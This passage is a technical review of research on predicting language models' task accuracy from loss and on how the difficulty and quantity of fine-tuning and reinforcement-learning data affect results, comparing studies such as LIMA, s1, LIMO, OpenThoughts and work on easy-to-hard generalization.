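For averages over many tasks, the link from loss to accuracy can be very reliable. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They related the average error rate to the loss L on general text:

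error = u − k × e^(−gL)

Here u is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and g are fitted constants. They predicted a large model's loss from its size and training data, then put that loss into this formula. The table shows how far the predictions for the largest model were from its real error rates, as a percentage of those rates. The runs used for fitting took a twentieth of the largest model's compute.

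| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

Average performance across tasks is predictable even though performance on single tasks is not, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Gadre and colleagues also made the average easier to predict by keeping only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. The forecast depended heavily on which models were included in the fit. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the error for RedPajama from 0.05% to 10.6%.

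Single tasks become easier to forecast when the target is loss instead of accuracy. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 small models on six datasets and measured their loss on the correct answers to 11 sets of test questions. A shifted power law connects the two losses:

L_task = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_task

E_train and E_task are the floors for models trained on that dataset, and K and κ are fitted. The curves extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times as much compute, though some tasks were noisy.

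On most of the test questions, κ was below 1, which means that a given reduction in training loss lowers the task loss more when the training loss is closer to its floor. For ARC-Easy and models trained on educational web text, K was 4.68 and κ was 0.36. With these constants, lowering the training loss from 1 nat above its floor to 0.5 reduces the task loss by 1.03 nats. The next reduction, from 0.5 to 0.25, is half as large but still lowers the task loss by 0.81 nats.

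Brandfonbrener and colleagues had less success predicting accuracy. Their fits were systematically wrong on several tasks because a power law has no upper limit, while a weak model's error rate levels off at the rate for guessing. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which loss on the correct answers does not measure. They did find that this loss had roughly the same relation to accuracy whatever the training dataset, whereas the relation between training loss and accuracy changed between datasets. Loss on the task itself is therefore a better stand-in for accuracy than training loss.

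*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to examine what shifts these curves. Changing the pre-training data moved the curves substantially. Changing the tokenizer usually had a small effect, and changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. A predictable loss doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task. The power law fitted the loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, for Mamba models that never did better than guessing.

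More recent work also suggests that loss predicts task performance among models trained on the same kind of text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve as a function of validation loss, across all model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data. For harder tasks, where accuracy was close to chance, the study used loss on the reference answer instead of accuracy. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they share a training corpus, although ability did not always rise as loss fell.

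All of these studies tested models without fine-tuning them, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuned models.

### How often a simple law fits

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) individually re-examined all 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, met this standard.

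Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. As loss fell, performance got worse in the first group, changed direction in the second, improved too noisily for a useful forecast in the third, showed no trend in the fourth, and stayed flat before rising sharply in the fifth. They set no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another team might sort borderline tasks differently. The share of tasks with a close fit also depends on the models tested. A task that is too hard for all of them will show no trend, even if larger models would improve on it steadily.

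The validation text could change which training data looked better. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve of score against loss when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text, while the C4 models looked better with code.

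Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks with results from a second set of models, which other researchers had trained on similar data. Three showed clearly different trends:

- **CommonsenseQA** changed direction in the first set but followed a clean law in the second. The first study had used fewer answer choices per question.
- **BoolQ**, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set, because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.
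- **MMLU** improved in both sets, but the shape and noisiness of the trend differed.

The two sets also differed in architecture, prompts and the number of worked examples in the prompt, so this comparison shows that a trend may not hold when the setup changes, but not which change was responsible. The 39% is compatible with the accurate forecasts of Gadre and colleagues, who predicted an average over selected tasks. Predicting performance on a single task, as a team fine-tuning for one task must do, is harder.

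### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Accuracy is hardest to extrapolate when every available model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to get around this. They wanted to predict when larger models would be able to do a task from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Smaller models that fail when prompted this way can often do the task after fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning data lets weaker models do it too.

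They described performance as flat until the pre-training loss L falls below a threshold T, and as a straight line after that:

performance = A × max(T − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

T(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

With more examples, T is higher, so a model with a worse pre-training loss can already do the task. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on subsets of the task data, including some with only a few hundred examples.
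2. Fit all the constants in both formulas together.
3. Reduce D to the number of examples in the prompt. The resulting T is the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one. They then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early the prediction still worked. For each task, the table compares the training compute of the first model that could do the task with that of the best model needed for a successful forecast.

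| Task | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

They count a prediction as successful if its error is at most 0.1 nats, which is a loose standard for planning. They also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, using Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They predicted a threshold about 0.15 nats below the largest model's loss, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats would make the predicted model size two to three times too large or too small. They could not check the forecast because they had no larger Llama 2 model.

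The method also requires training data for the task and many fine-tuning runs. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, and they expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

A newer method forecasts much further ahead by making the test easier instead of training the model. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of the solution to each problem, for instance with some words masked, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. They fitted accuracy as a single function of model scale and amount of help, then set the help to zero to forecast accuracy on the original test.

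With hints, results from models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 percentage points. The larger model's actual accuracy was 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs either a worked solution to every test problem or a stronger model. The forecast for the larger model used a stronger model that could see the solutions.

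### Loss and judged quality after fine-tuning

Teams often use validation loss to choose between fine-tuning runs. O'Neill and colleagues tested this practice on their four customer tasks. They trained one Qwen3 and one Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, using LoRA and full fine-tuning with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The task's automated judge then graded each of the 224 runs on its answers to 200 held-out examples. The analysis excludes four runs whose output did not end.

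The rank correlation between loss and quality is −1 if lower loss always goes with higher quality and 0 if the two are unrelated. For each model and method, it was calculated across all four tasks after they were put on a common scale. The correlations ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3 to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. When each task was taken separately, the correlation was negative in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and task. The two exceptions had only eight runs each, with very similar losses.

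Loss predicted task quality poorly across model families. O'Neill and colleagues compared nine models, six from Qwen3 and three from Llama, before fine-tuning them. Within each family, lower loss went with higher quality on every task, but the correlation across all nine models was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size but received lower grades. The families' different tokenizers may be part of the reason. Their pre-training data also differs, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pre-training data was the main factor that shifted their curves.

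These results support choosing a learning rate by loss. They are weaker evidence that loss predicts the effect of changing the data, because all runs on a given task used the same 5,000 examples. Using more examples or harder ones could lower the loss as much as a better learning rate does, but improve quality by a different amount. The training outputs had also passed the same kind of evaluation that the judge applied, so learning to predict them closely was likely to raise the grade. The correlation between loss and grade could be lower with training data that had not been screened this way.

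Task loss also does not capture changes in a model's other abilities. O'Neill and colleagues compared eight checkpoints trained with two optimizers and measured each one's sharpness, meaning how much its loss changes when the weights move slightly. Checkpoints with lower sharpness did better on the instruction-following test IFEval, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between sharpness and score. The correlation between loss and score was weaker, at −0.36.

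### Easy and hard test questions

An average score can hide opposite changes on easy and hard questions. For example, a test might have 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85% on the easy questions and falls from 30% to 10% on the hard ones, the model gains 40 correct answers and loses 40, so its total score stays at 70%.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) compared 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, divided into ten groups by difficulty. Difficulty was based on the probability that weaker models assigned to the correct option. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. These opposite trends roughly canceled out among the weaker models, so average performance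 stayed flat until performance on both groups rose.

One hard question was about how heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Weaker models gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four, apparently because they didn't account for the word "doesn't." A somewhat better model can do worse on such a question because it has learned the usual fact but not how to handle the negation.

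The sorting method may exaggerate the pattern. The weakest models give all options similar probabilities, while slightly stronger ones start to give higher probabilities to some options. Whether those options are correct determines whether a question is sorted as easy or hard, so the sorting itself produces some of the early divergence between the groups. Wu and Lo still found separate curves useful for forecasting. They fitted one to the easy questions and one to the hard ones, using only models from before the rise in accuracy, and the average of the two predicted that rise better than a single curve on three tests.

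Loss and accuracy weight easy and hard questions differently. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions with 500-token solutions and 200 hard ones with 8,000-token solutions. The hard questions are 20% of the test but contain 80% of the tokens, so the average loss per token mostly reflects the hard questions, while accuracy mostly reflects the easy ones. If a new training set lowers loss by 0.02 nats per token on the hard solutions and raises it by 0.02 on the easy ones, the average falls by 0.012 nats, even though the model may now solve fewer questions.

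Averaging loss over tokens can discard information that helps predict task accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard curves based on the average loss.

Reporting results separately for each level of difficulty, as Liu and colleagues did in 2026, avoids these problems but requires a larger test. An accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. With 50 questions per level, the standard error for each level is about 7 points, which is large enough to hide a moderate gain or loss.

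## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over easy, hard and few examples

Developers had to choose fine-tuning data before anyone had measured how difficulty affects scaling, and the available research gave conflicting advice. Some studies recommended a thousand or fewer carefully chosen examples, often very hard ones. Others found that easy examples prepare a model for hard questions almost as well as hard examples do, that training data should resemble what the model would already write, or that selection hardly matters with enough data.

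### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. For 300 open-ended requests, crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other systems. They rated its answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 58% with Google's Bard. They also tended to prefer it to the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples.

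To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They tested the effects of data quality and quantity on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the grade by half a point, but making the filtered set up to 16 times larger did not raise it further.

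Helpfulness grades may depend mostly on style, which a model can learn from few examples, so the plateau in LIMA's grades doesn't show that more data would fail to improve mathematics or programming. LIMA also didn't measure the difficulty of its examples, so it could not show which thousand to choose for a hard task. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues disputed LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis, reporting that performance after post-training improves as a power law in the number of examples.

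### Selecting for difficulty

Two studies from early 2025 applied the idea to reasoning problems. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with worked solutions from a Gemini model. They removed examples with technical or formatting faults and chose 384 from sources they trusted for the final set. From the rest, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, answered correctly. They then filled the remaining places in the set by picking a subject at random and a question within it, favoring longer solutions.

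They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the resulting 1,000 examples and on several alternatives. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

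The selected set nearly matched the full set and needed 7 GPU-hours of training instead of 394. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the scores in the first column correspond to 15, 11, 8 and 16 correct answers. The 95% interval for the full set's advantage over the selected set runs from −13 to +20 points, so the other 58,000 examples could still help substantially.

The experiment is also weak evidence that hard problems are better than easy ones. Training on the 1,000 examples with the longest solutions gave the highest GPQA score (59.6%) but the lowest MATH500 score (90.4%), and Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that difficulty has to be combined with quality and variety. They did not train on an easy set, and their random sample came from a pool of problems they had chosen to be challenging.

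Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared difficulty levels directly in *LIMO*. For their main dataset, they started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then kept only problems that much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed to solve. Balancing the subjects left 817 problems. Fine-tuning on these raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same model scored 50.2% after training on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts dataset and 6.5% after training on 100,000 from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems.

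NuminaMath made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, so the comparison is not mainly about the number of examples. Ye and colleagues blame the dataset's solutions, which nobody had selected for clear reasoning. To isolate the effect of the problems, they built three sets of 500 problems and had DeepSeek-R1 write all the solutions. The easiest set came from levels 1 and 2 of MATH, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the next from levels 3 to 5, and the hardest from past AIME contests. Choosing harder problems raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 16%, to 51.5%. The hardest set also gave the best result on MATH500, 91.2%, although it contained no MATH problems.

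This is the strongest evidence for hard data among the small-dataset studies, but two other factors could explain the result. Harder problems had longer solutions, so the hardest set contained more text. The hardest set also came from the same contest as the main test, AIME, which may have raised scores on that test, though not on MATH500.

Ye and colleagues also tested the effects of solution quality and the base model. Replacing the worst solutions to the same 500 problems with the best ones raised accuracy by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500, so solution quality mattered about as much as the choice of problems. The base model mattered more than either. When they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, on the full LIMO set, it scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024, 47 points below the newer model. They attribute the difference to the larger amount of good mathematics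 and code in the newer model's pre-training.

### More than a million examples

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) reached much higher scores with a small model by using far more data. Their paper, *OpenThoughts*, describes four generations of open reasoning datasets and the 7-billion-parameter models trained on them.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
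| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The recipe changed with each generation, so the table is not a scaling curve. Between the last two rows, the dataset grew by only about a fifth, yet the AIME 2025 score rose by nearly 15 points. The last version used different questions, and a different model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions.

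Tests within the final recipe provide better evidence that quantity helps. The teacher model could enlarge a dataset at least 16-fold by writing several answers to each question, and the larger sets gave significantly better results. Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the LIMO data and an updated version of the s1 data, and OpenThoughts3 outperformed both. The small sets may suit larger models better, since a 7-billion-parameter model has less knowledge for a few examples to bring out. But the 32-billion-parameter models also had room to improve. Muennighoff and colleagues list a model of that size that scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

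Difficulty still mattered with larger datasets. Guha and colleagues tested every step of their recipe in more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples each. The best ways to filter questions were to have a language model rate their difficulty or to prefer questions that received long responses. No method they tried for filtering answers brought a significant improvement. Taking questions from the one or two best sources also worked better than mixing 8 or 16 sources, which counts against choosing data for variety alone.

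### Easy questions and the supervision gap

The argument for easy data starts from a practical problem. If only experts can answer a question, and even they often make mistakes, hard training data is expensive and unreliable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, therefore asked how much of the benefit of hard examples a model can get from easy ones. They called their measure the supervision gap recovered:

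SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised)/(Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on the same hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the training examples, and "Unsupervised" means the model got no examples. If a model scores 50% without examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%.

The main experiments used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and placed eight or ten examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The table shows the results for six ways of separating easy examples from hard ones. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts.

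| Test | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | Expert rating 1 | Expert rating 3 | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | Recall and understanding | Analysis and evaluation | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |
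| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gap. The ARC results support this well, but the intervals for the other three tests are very wide, and those for StrategyQA and GSM8K extend down to little or no recovery. The same SGR can mean different losses in accuracy. On the full ARC test, ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy only from 86% to 92%, so recovering 70% of the gap instead of 100% would lower accuracy by less than two points. On GSM8K, eight examples raised accuracy from 5% to 56%, so the same shortfall would lower it by about 15 points.

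They also trained the model on 160 examples with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. Recovery stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA but was lower on GSM8K, which requires the longest reasoning. They suggest that examples of any difficulty draw out knowledge the model already has, an explanation that resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis. Trivial questions in the same format, such as which object is usually yellow, did not work as well as the best real examples, so the real examples apparently did more than show the format.

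Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science and mathematics questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024), a summary for a wider audience, describes third-grade questions as almost as good as college questions for training. That description fits the results for another model, Mixtral-8x7B, better than the 57% for Llama 2.

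Easy data can be a better use of a fixed budget even if each example improves accuracy less. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one and trained small classifiers on a language model's internal features, using between 10 and 320 examples. At the same total cost, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than hard data did. On MMLU, easy data was also better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

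### Easy solutions and easy judgments

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues tested the idea on longer mathematical solutions. They fine-tuned Llemma, a family of mathematics models, on solutions to MATH problems from either all five difficulty levels or only levels 1 to 3. The solutions came from two datasets, PRM800K, written by GPT-4, and MetaMATH, written by ChatGPT. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, which covers all five levels.

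| Model | Solutions | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Llemma 7B | MetaMATH | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Llemma 34B | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Llemma 34B | MetaMATH | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Leaving out the hard problems lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.2 points. Levels 4 and 5 make up more than half of MATH, so some of the drop may come from having fewer examples rather than easier ones. The drop was largest for the bigger model with the better solutions, which suggests that hard examples become more useful as the rest of the training improves.

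Sun and colleagues mainly conclude that a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems can also judge solutions to harder ones. They trained a reward model, which scores each step of a solution, only on problems from levels 1 to 3. It could pick out good solutions to harder problems, and it helped more on those than on easy ones. When they used its scores for reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained with answers from all levels. This result supports collecting easy data to train a reward model, but it does not show that easy data is enough for supervised fine-tuning.

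### The 2025 reply

Kordi and colleagues argue that both Hase and Sun overestimated how well training carries over between difficulty levels, and they attribute this partly to human difficulty labels. On MATH, their difficulty scores from item response theory had a correlation of 0.56 with answer length but −0.08 with the number of reasoning steps. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation with answer length was −0.28. A training set that humans rated "easy" may therefore include questions that are hard for models.

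They fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, for five epochs on one difficulty bin at a time. Each model generally improved most on the bins next to the one it had trained on, and less on distant ones. On MMLU-Pro, training Qwen2.5 14B on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones than it had been before fine-tuning.

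The pattern was not universal. On GSM8K, Qwen models showed moderate transfer between difficulty levels, while Llama models showed almost none in most bins. On ARC, training on any bin changed accuracy very little. The bins ranged from about 76 questions for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, to 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. Five passes over a hundred questions of any difficulty could harm a model that had already had extensive instruction training.

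The two groups also measured different things. If easy and hard training both raised accuracy on hard questions from 50% to 51%, Hase and colleagues would report full recovery because easy examples did as well as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues would report weak transfer because the gain was only one point. The results on ARC are close to this case. Kordi and colleagues' study cannot show whether easy or hard training is better for the hardest bin, because it used all the questions in each bin for training, leaving none to test a model trained on that bin.

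The 2025 study's results do agree with those of Hase and colleagues on the effect of distance, and both sets of results are compatible with training on a range of difficulties. However, the 2025 study trained on only one difficulty bin at a time, so it did not test whether a mixture would do better.

### Data that fits the model

According to Liu and colleagues, other researchers argue that fine-tuning data should stay close to what the base model already produces, and suggest that easier samples may therefore generalize better. In 2025, Zhang, Dai and Peng proposed a method that follows this approach by choosing, from the possible responses to an instruction, those with the lowest loss under the base model.

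This method selects responses, while Ye and colleagues selected problems, so the two can be combined even though they seem to contradict each other. Ye and colleagues looked for problems unlike those in the model's earlier training, on the grounds that unfamiliar problems force it to reason in new ways. An example can be both hard by failure rate and easy by model loss if a developer chooses a problem that the model usually fails to solve and then, from several correct solutions, trains on the one with the lowest loss.

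A study of models that process both images and text supports the concern about poorly fitting data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on standard data, 13.5% of which was hard, with the same model fine-tuned on only the easy and medium examples. Removing the hard examples improved accuracy on test data from other distributions. Hard examples produced larger gradients than easy ones throughout training and so changed the weights more, which means a small share of hard data can have a large influence on the final model. The tasks were image classification and locating objects from descriptions, so the result may not extend to worked solutions in mathematics.

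Xia and colleagues argued in 2024 that selection matters little for large datasets, where random choice does about as well as more elaborate methods. The s1 results are consistent with this when a team can train on the whole pool, since training on everything did about as well as training on the selected thousand examples. But a random thousand did worse than the selected thousand on all three tests. The two positions conflict less if selection mainly helps teams that can train on only a small part of their data.

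### The same split in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on written solutions. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of G answers to each problem. A checker gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

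Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers to a problem are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both correct and wrong answers is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

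With eight attempts, the chance is 99% for a problem the model solves 50% of the time, 57% for one it solves 10% of the time and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because the written solution provides a training signal at every token even if the model could never have found that solution itself.

According to Kordi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye found that GRPO worked best on the hardest examples when the labeling budget was limited, and that easy examples brought minimal gains. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) found no such advantage in small models. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems from either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels, and tested them on all five.

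| Model size | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on all levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The easier set also needed only about 45% of the training steps. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving out the hard problems even improved accuracy on level 5, from 12.5% to 14.9%. To check whether this improvement came from using fewer problems, Yadav and colleagues trained the same model on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easy set. The model did worse with this sample than with the full dataset, so for a fixed number of problems, the easier ones were better.

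They attribute the result to small models getting no reward on problems beyond their ability. They expect the trend to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more, but did not test any that large. The larger two models sometimes failed because they reached the length limit before giving an answer. A higher limit might have made some hard problems useful for training.

The disagreement may be about what counts as hard. Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty with a model, while Yadav and colleagues used the fixed difficulty levels of MATH. A model with 0.5 billion parameters may almost never solve a level 5 problem that a much larger model solves in half its attempts, and only the larger model gets a regular training signal from it.

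In on-policy distillation, a teacher model gives feedback on the tokens the student writes, so even wrong answers can be useful for training. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested this method with two training sets, the very easy GSM8K and the hardest problems from DeepMath-103K (rated above 8 on a scale from 1 to 9). Training on either set could be effective, but the resulting models generally did worse than those trained on a more varied mixture of problems.

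### Different conditions

Few of these studies test the same claim. The table covers those that describe their model and data in enough detail to be compared.

| Study | Training examples | Base model | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 | LLaMA 65B | None |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 or 59,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Failure of two models, solution length |
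| Ye and colleagues | 500 or 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Failure of several models, contest level |
| Guha and colleagues | 31,600 to 1.2 million | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rating by a model, response length |
| Hase and colleagues | 8 to 320 | Llama 2 70B | Six human measures, model loss |
| Sun and colleagues | About 45% or all of a MATH-based set | Llemma 7B and 34B | MATH level |
| Kordi and colleagues | About 76 to 1,200 | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1B to 14B | Item response theory |
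| Yadav and colleagues (reinforcement learning) | MATH levels 1–3 or 1–5 | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | MATH level |

The two studies in sharpest apparent conflict describe similar results with different emphasis. In the LIMO experiment, hard problems were clearly better, while Hase and colleagues found that easy examples recover most of the supervision gap. The results can be roughly compared using the supervision gap recovered (SGR), the share of the improvement from hard training data that easy data also provides. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5% before fine-tuning and 51.5% after training on LIMO's hardest 500 problems. If the reported 16% improvement over the easiest set means percentage points, that set gave about 35.5%. The SGR is then (35.5 − 16.5)/(51.5 − 16.5), or 54%, close to the 57% that Hase and colleagues found between third-grade and college questions. If the 16% is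 a relative improvement, the SGR is about 80%. In either case, easy problems provided at least half of the benefit of hard ones.

The findings on few and many examples also conflict less than they seem to. The s1 comparison was too imprecise to rule out a large gain from more data, and the LIMO comparison changed the problems and solutions along with the number of examples. Neither contradicts the gains that Guha and colleagues got from larger sets. The results from small sets do show that a strong base model can improve greatly with a thousand examples or fewer.

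Researchers still disagree about which problems to put in a small set. Liu and colleagues propose that the best difficulty rises with dataset size, and pruning theory also favors easy examples when data is scarce. Yet Ye and colleagues got their best results from the hardest of three sets with only 500 problems each. As in the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning experiment, strong pre-training may have made even a small set equivalent to plentiful data. Repeating the three-way comparison on the older Qwen1.5 model would test that explanation, but Ye and colleagues trained that model only on the hard LIMO set. Hase and colleagues varied both the number and difficulty of examples, but only up to 320 examples and only for classifiers on top of a frozen model.

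## 2026: dataset size and difficulty varied together

Most studies in the dispute over easy and hard data used only one or two dataset sizes. Liu and colleagues (ICML 2026) varied size and difficulty together to test whether the best difficulty depends on the amount of data. They found that small training sets work best with fairly easy problems and large ones with harder problems, which they argue helps explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other.

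### A puzzle in three datasets

They first split each of three datasets into thirds by the length of the reference solution, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on each third. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for the two mathematics datasets and on MMLU for the science dataset.

| Dataset | Shortest solutions | Middle third | Longest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
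| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath (200,000 examples) | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience (200,000 examples) | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

With the same model and test, the middle third of OpenR1-Math was clearly the best part to train on, while in OpenMath the shortest solutions were best. No fixed rule, such as always training on the hardest third, fits both results.

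Liu and colleagues took training sets of different sizes from OpenR1-Math and removed either the shortest or the longest 10% of solutions. In small sets, removing the longest solutions raised accuracy on MATH500, and removing the shortest made little difference. In large sets, removing the longest solutions lowered accuracy, and removing the shortest raised it.

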